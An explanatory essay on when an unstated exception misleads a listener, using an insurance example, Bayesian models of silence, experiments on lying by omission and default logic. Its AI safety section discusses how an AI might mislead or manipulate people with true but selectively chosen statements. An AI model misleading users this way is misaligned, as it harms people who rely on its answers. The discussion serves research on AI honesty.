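# How a listener's prior beliefs and default inferences decide whether an omission misleads

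## What makes an omission misleading

In the study of deception, an omission is a fact that a speaker knows and leaves unsaid. Nearly everything people say contains omissions, and most of them do no harm, because no listener draws a wrong conclusion from them. Philosophers have tried to say which omissions mislead, courts have to rule on them, and people who build and test AI systems now have to decide when a system has misled its user without saying anything false. The question is hard because the same sentence can give one listener a false belief and do another no harm.

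Suppose an adviser tells four customers that a travel policy "covers medical costs abroad". This is generally true, but the policy excludes injuries from off-piste skiing (skiing away from a resort's marked runs), and the adviser does not mention this. Off-piste skiing is an unstated exception, meaning a case the speaker does not mention in which a general statement fails.

Ana will ski off-piste next month, and she assumes that advisers mention exclusions. She hears of none, so she concludes that the policy will pay if she breaks a leg skiing off-piste. Ben might ski and has never thought about exclusions. Cleo is an insurance broker who knows that policies usually exclude sports like off-piste skiing. Dan reasons as Ana does, but he never skis.

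Ana and Dan leave with the same false belief. They reached it by a default inference, a conclusion a listener draws automatically unless someone blocks it. Cleo does not share it because of her prior belief, the probability she gave to an exclusion before the adviser spoke. That probability was high, and a general remark about medical costs does little to lower it.

Ana and Dan differ in their stake, which is how much it matters to the listener's own aims whether the belief is true. Ana could face a hospital bill in Switzerland, while Dan could hold his false belief for forty years without losing any money. So the two conditions, a false belief and a stake in its truth, don't always occur together.

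| | Has a stake in off-piste cover | Has no stake in it |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds a false belief about it** | Ana | Dan |
| **Holds no false belief about it** | Ben; Cleo, if she skis | Cleo, if she does not ski |

Ben's place in the table could change, because a listener can keep drawing conclusions from a general statement after the conversation ends. When he signs the form, he has no view about off-piste skiing. Three weeks later, he might stand at the edge of a marked run, wonder for the first time whether his insurance would pay if he skied beyond it, remember the adviser's sentence and decide that it would. He would then belong with Ana in the table, and the adviser's sentence would be his reason for the belief.

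### Lying, misleading and withholding

Did the adviser lie to Ana? On the traditional definition, which James Edwin Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement that he believes to be false, to another person, intending that person to believe it. The adviser believes what he says. It is also true in the way that general statements usually are, since people who say that a shop opens on Sundays do not mean Easter Sunday too. (A customer who took the sentence as a promise about every possible medical cost would have taken it for something false, and some customers no doubt do.)

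To mislead someone is to cause a false belief, on purpose or by accident. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for doing it on purpose. A true statement can mislead. In an example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it leaves out that she had a date with him the night before.

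Whether someone has lied depends only on their words and state of mind, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. But misleading someone, like deceiving them, requires that they end up with a false belief. A transcript of the adviser's conversation, even one that included his private thoughts, therefore could not show whether he misled anybody unless we also knew who was listening.

Withholding again depends only on the speaker, so the adviser withholds the exclusion from all four customers. Keeping someone ignorant is an effect on the listener, and it varies among the four. The adviser keeps Ben ignorant of the exclusion, but he cannot keep Cleo ignorant of it because she already knows to expect it.

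Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, argues that silence may amount to lying where the context makes it a communication. Mahon cites a Californian case, *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a prospective juror kept his hand down while the court questioned the panel. The court treated this as answering "no", and the false answer as perjury. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lying by Omission*, describe the "warrant canary", which internet companies can use to reveal a secret government order for their users' data. The law may forbid a company to say that it has received such an order, so it announces every day that it has received none, and says nothing on the day one arrives. Customers who follow the announcements learn of the order at once, while everyone else learns nothing from the silence.

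### Eight forms of deception

In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan produced what is still the most thorough classification of these cases. They sorted deceptions by whether the deceiver brings the result about (commission) or merely lets it happen (omission), and by whether the listener gains a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief, or fails to gain one. The eight resulting types are set out here with insurance examples in place of the philosophers' own.

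| What happens to the listener | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | The adviser says that the policy covers off-piste skiing | The adviser watches a customer misread the brochure and says nothing |
| Keeps a false belief | The adviser talks a customer out of checking a mistaken assumption | A customer arrives sure of being covered, and the adviser does not correct her |
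| Loses a true belief | The adviser distracts a forgetful customer until the exclusion slips her mind | The adviser sees her getting distracted and lets her forget |
| Goes without a true belief | The adviser tears the exclusions page out of the brochure | The adviser never brings the exclusion up |

Under Chisholm and Feehan's test for the second row, someone causes a false belief to continue if the listener would have given it up if not for what the deceiver did. The same kind of test helps to separate two results that are easy to confuse when the speaker has merely kept quiet. The belief is a created false belief if the silence produced or strengthened it, and a false belief left standing if the listener already held it and the speaker did not correct it.

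Ana's case does not fit neatly into the table, because her false belief depended on both the true thing the adviser told her and what he kept back. His sentence is usually called a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what the speaker leaves out. A pure omission is silence on a matter about which the speaker has said nothing that the silence could make misleading. A colleague at the next desk who knew about the exclusion, but overheard nothing and never discussed the policy with Ana, would be guilty of a pure omission at most. By the but-for test, the adviser is closer to the commission column than his colleague, because without his sentence Ana would have had no particular reason to think she was covered.

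Many philosophers deny that the bottom two rows of the table describe deception, since the listener ends up with no false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. They argue that leaving someone ignorant may be wrong, but it is not deceiving him. Chisholm and Feehan themselves conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not count hiding the truth as deception.

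The objection seems right. If leaving people ignorant counted as deceiving them, everyone would constantly be deceiving everyone else about almost everything, and a rule against deception would be worthless. This means the adviser has not deceived Ben at the moment of sale. But Ben can still draw a false conclusion from the adviser's words later, on the mountain. We would miss this if we considered only what he believed when he left the office.

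On Mahon's account, a deceiver must also bring about evidence, and the false belief must rest on that evidence. Getting someone to believe in vampires by writing a book of bogus research for him to read is deception, but implanting the belief by operating on his brain is not. Silence can be evidence for Ana because she expects that an adviser who knew of an exclusion would mention it. How much evidence it gives depends on how strong that expectation is, and a customer who has no such expectation gets none.

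### Is not telling a kind of deceiving?

In *The morality of deception*, the philosopher William Lycan finds a large and principled break between lying or misleading and simply not revealing something one knows. Many people instead talk as though lying, deliberate misleading, concealment and "lies of omission", withholding, and a mere lack of transparency form a smooth scale, each a little less deceptive and a little less bad than the one before. Lycan also finds no good argument that a flat lie is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving someone by what one's words imply. He allows that a person can deceive by silence in some contexts, and that silence can be wrong for reasons unrelated to deception.

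Lycan's break is worth having for the reason just given about rules that forbid everything, but the insurance case shows that it may be hard for the speaker to locate. The adviser said the same sentence to four people. He misled Ana but merely didn't reveal something to Ben, at least until Ben reached the mountain, even though he acted the same way with both. So if the break is principled, the principle has to take account of the listener as well as the utterance.

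Ordinary speakers also seem to recognise something like the break. Chernak and colleagues ran five experiments with American adults recruited online, most of them about two shop owners, Mary and Bob. Mary asks Bob to let her know when they are running short of lime-green paint, so that they can buy more. Bob would rather stop stocking it. When the paint runs low, he either tells Mary that they have plenty or does not inform her. When Bob spoke falsely, 92% of participants said he had lied. When he kept silent, 58% said so, which with about fifty people in each group is not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

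The researchers suspected that some of those people had answered yes because the question gave them no other way to disapprove of Bob. So in the third experiment they let participants tick any of four descriptions: that Bob withheld information, told Mary that they had enough, lied to her, or misled her. Only 6% said that silent Bob had lied, while 96% said that he had withheld information. When Bob spoke falsely, 83% still said that he had lied. Across six further scenarios and 616 people, 15% called the omission a lie and 87% called the false statement a lie. The researchers conjecture that people who call an omission a lie do so "for lack of a better word", and the drop from 58% to 6% makes that persuasive.

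More surprisingly, only a quarter of participants ticked "misled" for silent Bob, even though Mary had asked him to speak up and would presumably take his silence to mean that there was paint. One possible reason is that participants were never told what Mary came to believe. They knew what Bob did, which is enough to judge whether he lied, but they had to guess at its effect on Mary to judge whether he misled her.

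In another experiment, Bob explicitly either agreed or refused to be responsible for telling Mary about the paint, then said nothing when it ran low. When he had agreed, 85% of participants called his silence a lie, compared with 41% when he had refused. Mary could rely on hearing from Bob only if he had agreed, but the difference does not directly measure how her expectations change the meaning of silence. Participants may have thought that Bob lied earlier, by agreeing in bad faith, and the researchers themselves call the experiment inconclusive.

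They also varied how much was at stake. In one version the paint was running low, and in the other it had tested positive for toxins. The share who called Bob's silence a lie rose from 14% in the first version to 25% in the second. The difference was not statistically significant, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of this size. The result fits the two-by-two table well enough, because a high stake makes an omission worse without changing what kind of act it is.

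### Why the question arose in AI safety

AI safety researchers became interested in misleading omissions while working on how to get powerful AI systems to share human values. This is difficult, partly because nobody can write those values down in full. Getting an AI to be honest seems easier, and if people could rely on its honesty, they might be able to apply their own values by reviewing its proposals and rejecting the ones they dislike.

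*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) argues that AI systems could meet more precise standards of truthfulness than the ones people hold each other to. The lies it addresses are verbal falsehoods. The adviser's sentence contains none, so an AI adviser could fully meet a standard against falsehoods and still send Ana up the mountain uninsured. Widening the standard enough to protect her creates problems.

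In his October 2023 post "How to solve deception and still fail," Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher who works on how machines might learn human values, disputed the idea that all will be well as long as people stay in control and the AI does not deceive them. He argued that people are too easy to persuade for this to be enough. In his view, they can be talked into a great deal with true statements in the right order, and a process that selects plans for winning human approval will find the plans that sound good. He compared this to the case of King Midas, who honestly wanted more gold.

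One reader answered that the owners of a very capable, non-deceptive AI would surely begin by asking it which questions they would regret asking, and what precautions to take. Another commenter replied that a "non-deceptive AI" might not be possible. The commenter argued that no AI can avoid misleading its user about everything, because any statement moves some of the listener's expectations towards the truth and others away from it. The listener learns both the content of the statement and the fact that this speaker chose to make it. An AI that never misleads in ways people consider important is a coherent aim, but such an AI must understand what people value and choose its answers accordingly. In the commenter's view, that puts the aim closer to alignment, the project of getting AI systems to want what people want, than to non-deception.

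The impossibility claim seems less extreme once one tries to repair the adviser's sentence. If he adds that the policy excludes off-piste skiing, Ana is no longer misled. But a scuba diver in the same queue may assume that he is listing every excluded sport, and wrongly conclude that diving is covered. He could read out all forty pages of exclusions, and then most customers would stop listening before the one that concerned them. So he has to choose which wrong conclusions to prevent, and he cannot choose sensibly without some idea of what his customers care about. Joe Collman takes a similar view of AI deception. He doubts that anyone will find a general solution to all kinds of deception without a fairly general solution to alignment.

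The commenter also warned that if "deception" has no fixed meaning, people can wait for an outcome they dislike and then say that the AI must have deceived them, even though the outcomes they like also came with misleading statements about matters they did not notice or mind. Strict definitions avoid this but let some harmful cases through.

To avoid misleading people in ways that matter, an adviser needs to know what they assume as well as what is at stake for them. Suppose Cleo is taking the same trip as Ana, to the same slopes, with the same savings and the same dread of a hospital bill, but the two women make different assumptions. An adviser who knew perfectly what both women value would find no difference between them. He would still not know that his silence misleads one and leaves the other's beliefs unchanged.

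A concept is value-laden if nobody can apply it reliably without knowing a lot about what people care about. "Misleading in a way that matters" is value-laden almost by definition, because what matters depends on what people care about. It is less obvious whether "producing a false belief" is value-laden too. The hope that honesty is the smaller aim depends a good deal on whether an adviser could work out what Ana assumes without first learning what she wants.

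## How a listener draws a conclusion from silence

Ana treated the adviser's silence about exclusions as evidence that there were none. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the strength of that evidence.

The calculation needs two numbers, and both describe the listener. One is her prior belief in an off-piste exclusion, p. The other is the expected disclosure rate, d, which is the probability, in her eyes, that the adviser would have mentioned the exclusion if it existed. Assume for now that advisers never invent exclusions, so an adviser with none to report always says nothing. Silence can then come about in two ways. Either the exclusion exists and the adviser leaves it out, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no exclusion, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. After silence, then, the probability that the exclusion exists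 is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Ana starts out thinking there is an even chance that her policy contains an exclusion (p = 0.5), and she is confident that an adviser would mention one (d = 0.9). Out of a hundred policies like hers, fifty would contain the exclusion, and advisers would mention it for forty-five of those and say nothing for five. They would also say nothing for the fifty policies without it. Ana would therefore meet silence fifty-five times, and the exclusion would exist in five of those cases, or one in eleven (about 0.09).

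| | Prior belief (p) | Expected disclosure rate (d) | Probability of an exclusion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cleo | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The rule is simpler in odds, because silence multiplies the odds of an exclusion by 1 − d. Cleo thinks advisers mention exclusions about half the time, so silence halves her odds from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and she remains almost sure there is an exclusion. Even if she trusted advisers as much as Ana does, her probability would fall only to 0.66. If Ana had Cleo's lower opinion of advisers, her own probability would fall only to 0.33, and she would probably read the small print.

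The adviser's silence created Ana's false belief. If she had bought the same policy from a machine at the airport, her probability would have stayed at 0.5 and she might have looked the matter up. Ben already believed he was covered, and the silence failed to correct him. He would have been almost as sure if he had bought from the machine, since the silence raised his confidence by only half a percentage point. Ben has never thought about exclusions, so his 0.05 is only the answer he would have given if someone had asked him.

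### Would the adviser have said so?

Ana's expected disclosure rate is the probability that the adviser knows of the exclusion multiplied by the probability that he would mention it if he knew. If she puts each at 0.95, the rate is about 0.9.

A customer can reach a low d by doubting either the seller's knowledge or the seller's willingness to tell her. Suppose a trainee would gladly tell her everything but has only a 30% chance of knowing about the exclusion. Then d is a little under 0.3, and silence lowers her probability that the exclusion exists from 0.5 to about 0.42. An experienced seller on commission, who certainly knows but mentions exclusions only 30% of the time, would leave her at 0.41. The two silences change her estimate by almost the same amount, but she should follow them up differently, because if she asks outright about off-piste skiing, the trainee will have to look it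 up, while the experienced seller will have to either tell her or lie.

People often reason this way about the news. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used the common phrase for it as a chapter title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In an Illinois Times article, he recalls telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades. The friend denied it because he thought he would have heard. Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut". Readers can safely use it to conclude that the Eiffel Tower hasn't collapsed, but not to judge conditions in the local prison, which their favourite newspaper may never cover.

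Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss Goldberg's five conditions for a belief of this kind to be reliable. Roughly, there must be a source, it must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed, the source must have stayed silent, and the listener would have to have received any report it made. In the insurance case, time matters because an adviser who hasn't mentioned exclusions in the first minute may be about to, so Ana learns more from his silence if it lasts until she signs. She might also have missed a remark about exclusions. If there is a one in ten chance that she would have missed it while looking for her passport, her effective d falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and she should end at 0.16 instead of 0.09.

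Goldberg's friend went wrong because his d was too high, and Ana's might be too. If advisers really mention this exclusion only 30% of the time, her final probability should have been 0.41, and she has been careless. But if they mention it 90% of the time, she has made no mistake and is the one customer in eleven for whom good reasoning from silence gives the wrong answer. A speaker can therefore mislead a listener who reasons perfectly, because her trust in people like him is usually justified.

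### Arguments from ignorance

People readily infer that a drug is safe when careful trials have found no side effects. Logic textbooks, however, have long treated inference from missing evidence as a fallacy, the "argument from ignorance", and often illustrate it with the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that such arguments have a good form and that the textbook examples are weak ones.

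Whether an inference from silence is good depends on how complete the body of information is, which Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, call epistemic closure. A railway timetable is closed, so if it does not list Hatfield, the train does not stop there. In the formula, d = 1, and silence lowers the probability to zero from any prior short of certainty. At the other extreme is Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for anyone to see. Nobody would have reported it even if it were there, so d = 0 and the lack of reports leaves the probability unchanged.

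Hahn and colleagues imagine someone organising a staff picnic, who reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is no evidence that Smith is coming, but if everyone has replied, it means he is. Most cases fall in between, and the more people have replied, the stronger the evidence that he is coming.

In an experiment testing whether people grasp this, 72 students rated arguments about a train timetable, a library catalogue, a set of hospital notes and a newspaper archive. They always found arguments from silence less convincing than arguments from a positive statement, but how much less depended on the topic. Even arguments with the same form as the ghost example averaged 3.4 out of 10, reliably above zero. In another experiment, arguments from a good source scored 5.6 on the same scale and those from a poor one 3.2. These ratings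 measure how convincing an argument is, so they can't confirm the formula's exact numbers, but they do show that people consider the source as well as the form of the argument when they judge an argument from silence.

### Faint praise

The adviser's silence reassured Ana, but silence can also alarm a listener. If a maths teacher recommends a pupil for a mathematics degree by writing only that he is punctual, the reader will think less of the pupil. This puzzled Bayesians, since punctuality is a good quality and learning of it should not lower anyone's opinion of him.

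Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, explain the inference from silence by distinguishing three things a teacher writing a reference could do: say that the pupil is good at maths, say that he is bad at it, or not mention it. A teacher would almost certainly mention that a pupil was gifted at maths, but would often keep quiet about a weak one out of kindness. Silence is therefore more likely if the pupil is weak.

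The adviser also has a third option, which the simple formula leaves out, since he could say outright that the policy covers off-piste skiing. Call the probability that he would do so, if it were true, r. The probability of an exclusion after silence becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

When r is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. When r equals d, the listener learns nothing from silence, and when r is larger than d, silence raises the listener's estimate of the chance of an exclusion. If Ana had told the adviser about her trip and thought there was an even chance he would confirm good news, his silence would lower her estimate only to 0.17.

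Harris and colleagues tested their account on 95 Cardiff undergraduates, who read a university application from a fictional student, James Driver, and rated whether Newcastle should accept him to study maths. Some then read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Ratings fell when this came from the teacher who had taught him maths throughout his A-level course. They did not reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term, as one would expect if readers thought the tutor didn't know how good he was at maths. The same words from the teacher raised ratings if they followed strong praise of James's mathematical ability, because the reference no longer left that out.

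The experimenters also asked each student how likely the referee would be to praise James's maths, criticise it or leave it out, both if James were good at maths and if he were not. Of the 62 students with usable data who had read only the faint praise, 58 gave answers implying that silence should count against James. None of the other four lowered their rating, though four people are too few to prove much. Predictions from each student's own answers correlated with the actual ratings at 0.43, which is respectable for a model with no adjustable parameters but leaves most of the variation between students unexplained. The contrast between teacher and tutor is better evidence, although it only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

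### Where the expected disclosure rate comes from

So far we have taken the listener's value of d as given. The Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models of conversation, derives it from assumptions about what speakers are trying to do. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates the framework with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one of them in mind and may say only one word. She says "blue", and the listener has to work out which object she means.

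The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who considers only what words mean. When he hears "blue", he gives each blue object a probability of one half. A speaker then chooses her word with this listener in mind. If she means the blue circle, "circle" would identify it for certain and "blue" would give him only an even chance, so she says "circle" two times out of three and "blue" one time out of three. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so she says each half the time. Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons about that speaker. When he hears "blue", he compares how often she would say it for the square (one half) and for the circle (one third), and gives the square 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle.

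These figures assume that he had no prior reason to expect one object more than the other. If he had thought before she spoke that the circle was nine times as likely as the square, he would still favour the circle by six to one. He would make the same inference from what she didn't say, but his prior belief would outweigh it. Cleo reasons the same way with the adviser.

The same steps produce a value for d when the adviser chooses between "covers medical costs abroad" and "covers medical costs abroad except for off-piste skiing". A literal listener with no prior leaning gives an exclusion an even chance after the short sentence and is certain of it after the long one. In the framework, the speaker picks each sentence in proportion to the chance that it leads the literal listener to the truth, raised to a power α that measures how reliably he chooses the more useful sentence. If the exclusion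 exists, the probability d that he mentions it is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.5^α). This is 0.67 when α is 1 and 0.89 when α is 3, which is about what Ana expects of him. The models also account for the speaker's effort. If the effort of saying the extra words halves the value of the longer sentence, d drops to 0.5, which is Cleo's estimate after years of hearing people skip the small print.

In principle the recursion could go on forever, with the adviser thinking about Ana thinking about the adviser, but people don't take it far. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) limits its listeners to two levels, citing experiments in which players of strategic games rarely went deeper. Even one level is enough to mislead Ana. The literal listener is safe from this kind of half-truth because he takes the adviser to have said nothing either way about skiing,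 so he keeps worrying.

Listeners stop making the inference when they have reason to think a speaker's choice of words means little. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews eye-tracking experiments in which people followed instructions about objects. Normally, someone who hears an object described by its size assumes that the speaker is distinguishing it from another of a different size, and looks accordingly. Grodner and Sedivy found no sign of this with a speaker whom listeners had reason to think unreliable. Gardner and colleagues later gave listeners no warning, but their speaker used too many or too few adjectives and called things by the wrong names, and the effect was no longer detectable. So d can vary between individual speakers as well as between types of speaker, and a listener can revise it within a conversation.

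### Speakers with something to sell

Most insurance advisers want the customer to buy. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) adds such motives to the framework by assuming that the speaker wants to persuade the listener as well as inform him. A listener who knows this expects the speaker to present the best evidence he has. If that evidence is weak, the listener concludes that there was nothing better, and may become less inclined to believe what the speaker wanted him to believe.

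They tested this on 723 people with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant saw all five and could show one to a judge. The contestant earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks' average length was above five inches (or, for some participants, below five). Participants first said which stick they thought a contestant would show, and then played the judge. Two-thirds expected the contestant to show the most favourable stick. When these people saw a stick only an inch on the favourable side of the midpoint, their average rating fell to 35, where 50 meant no leaning either way. The other third stayed at 50.

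Everyone who saw that stick had the same evidence, but their conclusions varied with what they thought the contestant would have done with a better stick. The experimenters measured those expectations rather than assigning them, so some other difference between the two groups might explain the result. They also told everyone about the contestants' incentives and made them think through the contestants' choices beforehand. Few insurance customers get such preparation, so the share who reason like the suspicious two-thirds is probably lower among them.

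Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, modelled how credulous and vigilant listeners learn from speakers who may be biased. Their example is an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Credulous listeners assume that speakers want to inform them, so they learn quickly from speakers who do but are easily misled by those who don't. Vigilant listeners allow for possible bias by considering what else the speaker could have said. They get closer to the truth, even when the speaker cares only about persuading them, but they take longer.

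The insurance example shows why. Suppose a customer thinks an exclusion is as likely as not, and three advisers, working independently, don't mention one. If she is credulous and sets d at 0.9, each silence divides her odds of an exclusion by ten, leaving a probability of about one in a thousand. If she is vigilant and sets d at 0.2, the probability is still 0.34, so she keeps checking. She will find the exclusion if there is one, and otherwise waste an afternoon.

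She can also ask what a salesman would have said if the policy did cover off-piste skiing. He would probably have boasted about it, so his silence suggests an exclusion, even though it reassured Ana. If the chance that he mentions an exclusion is d = 0.2 and the chance that he mentions coverage is r = 0.7, a single silence raises her probability of an exclusion from 0.5 to 0.73.

Fang and colleagues' vigilant listener is an ideal, and real people seem to fall short of it. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess a rectangle's size and position from clues. The clues came from a helpful source, a random one, or sources that could mislead but not lie. The researchers found limits in how well people reasoned about the random and misleading clues.

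### Does an omission mislead only those who infer that there is no exception?

An unstated exception can mislead a listener even if she does not fully infer that there is no exception. Ana, who was meant to be the clear case of a misled listener, still gives the exclusion a probability of 0.09.

Suppose that extra cover for off-piste skiing costs £30, that Ana has a 1% chance of an injury there, and that the hospital bill would be £30,000. If the policy excludes such injuries, going without the extra cover costs her £300 on average. Her expected loss without it is therefore £300 times the probability of an exclusion, and she should buy the cover if that is more than £30. Before the adviser spoke, her expected loss was £150. After his silence it is £27, so she declines, though with the same beliefs she would have bought the cover at £25. Had she put d at 0.85 instead of 0.9, her expected loss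 would have been £39, and she would have bought the cover at £30. The adviser's silence can therefore lead Ana to decline the cover by making an exclusion seem less likely, even if she is never sure that there isn't one.

One could relax the claim to count any shift towards "no exception" as an inference. Cleo's drop from 0.95 to 0.90 would then count too. In the simple formula, silence about a real exception shifts every listener at least slightly towards "no exception", unless their d is zero or they were already certain. The claim becomes true, but only because the adviser now counts as misleading almost everyone.

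Ben's case raises a different difficulty because he never considered exclusions. In Franke and de Jager's model of unawareness, someone unaware of a question implicitly believes an answer to it, meaning that the same answer holds in every situation he considers. This differs from considering a possibility and giving it a probability of zero. Ben signs the form as if the policy had no exclusions because he imagines no situation in which it has one. If he later skis off-piste without wondering about his insurance, he has never inferred anything from the adviser's silence. He is still uninsured, and his bill would be as large as Ana's. But it seems wrong to say that the silence misled him, because he would have behaved the same way without it.

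The result is different if Ben does stop at the edge of the marked run and wonder whether he is covered. A warning sign might make him take the possibility of an exclusion seriously for the first time, with a probability of, say, 0.4. He then recalls the adviser and thinks that anyone selling ski insurance would surely have mentioned an exclusion, so he puts d at 0.8. That lowers his probability of an exclusion to 0.12, and he ducks under the rope. The adviser's silence barely affected his beliefs at the counter, but three weeks later it has led him to a false one.

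Some omissions also mislead without any inference from silence. An example comes from an online discussion of how an AI might manipulate people. Someone has to choose between two options and expects a return of 1 from the first and 2 from the second. The true returns are 1/2 and 2/3, so both estimates are too high but in the right order, and he picks the second option and gets 2/3. Then somebody shows him plenty of accurate data about the second option and none about the first. He learns that the second option returns 2/3, still expects 1 from the first, and switches. He ends up with 1/2, a quarter less than before, although every figure he saw was true and his beliefs about the two returns are now much more accurate overall.

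He drew no conclusion from the missing data. He already held his false belief about the first option, and nothing corrected it. But he also formed a new false belief, that the first option is better than the second, which he would not have formed if he had seen data on both options or on neither. So the "only if" claim is false for comparisons. An adviser who truthfully lists the faults of one policy and says nothing about its rival can create the same kind of false belief, even in a customer who infers nothing from the silence.

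A different prior removes the harm. If the listener had expected 0.6 from the first option, he would have stayed with the second after learning the truth about it. He also stays with the second if he keeps his original estimates but suspects that both came from the same over-optimistic brochure, because bad news about one option then lowers his estimate of the other. In the example each estimate has a variance of 1. If the correlation between them is ρ, learning that the second option returns 2/3 lowers his estimate of the first from 1 to 1 − 4ρ/3. That is below 2/3 whenever ρ is above 1/4, so even a fairly mild suspicion of the brochure keeps him on the better option.

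## Where default assumptions come from

Before Ana walked into the office, she had ideas about insurance and about how much advisers tell their customers. Without them, she could not have concluded anything from the adviser's silence. She probably picked up her ideas about insurance as she learned what words like "cover" mean, and her ideas about advisers from a lifetime of conversations.

Knowing a word largely means knowing what its typical examples are like. In *Deception by default*, Kornai finds evidence for this in the words people have for exceptions. English speakers say "fat-free" because they expect food to contain fat, and "blind" because they expect people to be able to see. Similarly, insurers sell "winter sports cover" as an extra, so anyone who knows the phrase can guess that an ordinary policy excludes winter sports. A customer who has never heard it may not make that inference.

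General statements also describe typical cases. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, yet someone who hears that there is a bird in the garden will assume it can fly. The adviser's sentence works the same way. He can defend it because everyone knows such statements have exceptions, but Ana applies it to her own trip as if it had none.

### Birds, penguins and default rules

In ordinary logic, new information never removes a conclusion. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies, whatever else we learn about him. Everyday reasoning is different, as the classic example in *A Tutorial on Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Dix and Konolige) shows. If all we know about Tweety is that he is a bird, we conclude that he can fly, but we take that back when we learn that he is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because the set of conclusions can shrink as the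 information grows.

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter took up this kind of reasoning in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), and soon afterwards published a logic for it. His default rules have the form

A : B / C

This means that if you have established A, and nothing you know rules out B, you may conclude C. The rule for birds is

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

Suppose we also know that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. When we hear only that Tweety is a bird, nothing we know rules out his flying, so the rule lets us conclude that he flies. When we hear that he is a penguin, we still know he is a bird, but we can now prove that he doesn't fly, so the rule no longer applies and we withdraw the conclusion.

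Ana's reasoning has the same structure. She assumes a medical cost abroad is covered unless she knows of something that rules it out. The policy excludes off-piste injuries, which would block that assumption, but the adviser withheld this fact.

The rule requires only that nothing the reasoner knows rules out B. He need not have looked for contrary evidence or even thought of the question. This rule therefore describes Ben better than Bayes' rule does. Ben has no real probability for an exclusion, because he has never considered one, but he can still act on the default that insurance pays. The rule also allows more conclusions the less a person knows, so listeners who know little tend to be confident.

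Cleo's knowledge that policies exclude risky sports is also a default, since they only usually do. One of her rules therefore implies that the policy covers a broken leg and the other implies that it doesn't, and whichever she applies first blocks the other. Reiter's logic allows either set of conclusions without ranking them. People usually follow the more specific rule, as when they conclude that a penguin can't fly even though birds usually can. Treating an off-piste injury is a specific kind of medical cost, so Cleo concludes that the policy won't pay for it.

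Some defaults have little to do with what usually happens. Antoniou gives the example of the presumption of innocence, which in Reiter's notation is

accused(x) : innocent(x) / innocent(x)

A court can follow this rule even if most defendants are guilty, because convicting an innocent person would be so bad. For a similar reason, a cautious traveller could adopt the opposite default to Ana's and assume that no policy covers a dangerous activity until somebody tells her it does. This default makes sense even if she thinks exclusions are uncommon, because checking takes five minutes and a wrong guess could cost her £30,000.

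### Why nobody can list all the exceptions

The rule that birds fly can't list all its exceptions. Penguins and ostriches don't fly, nor do newly hatched chicks, birds with broken wings or birds in small boxes, and however long the list gets, someone can add to it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which works only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, doesn't leak and isn't chained to the bank.

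McCarthy's solution, which he called circumscription, was to replace the list of exceptions with a single catch-all condition, so that a bird flies unless something prevents it. The reasoner then assumes that there are as few obstacles as his knowledge allows. This is a reasonable way to solve practical problems, but it also means that a listener treats every obstacle she hasn't heard of as absent.

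Insurance policies also leave exceptions unstated. The adviser's policy has forty pages of exclusions, but it may not mention that the insurer could go bankrupt before Ana makes her claim. So even an adviser who tried to state every exception would leave some out. This excuses him for omitting some exceptions, but it doesn't excuse any particular omission. He knew the policy excluded off-piste skiing and could have said so in five words.

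### What people expect from conversation

Speakers have to leave most things out, so listeners need some idea of what a speaker would have included. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate and to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more.

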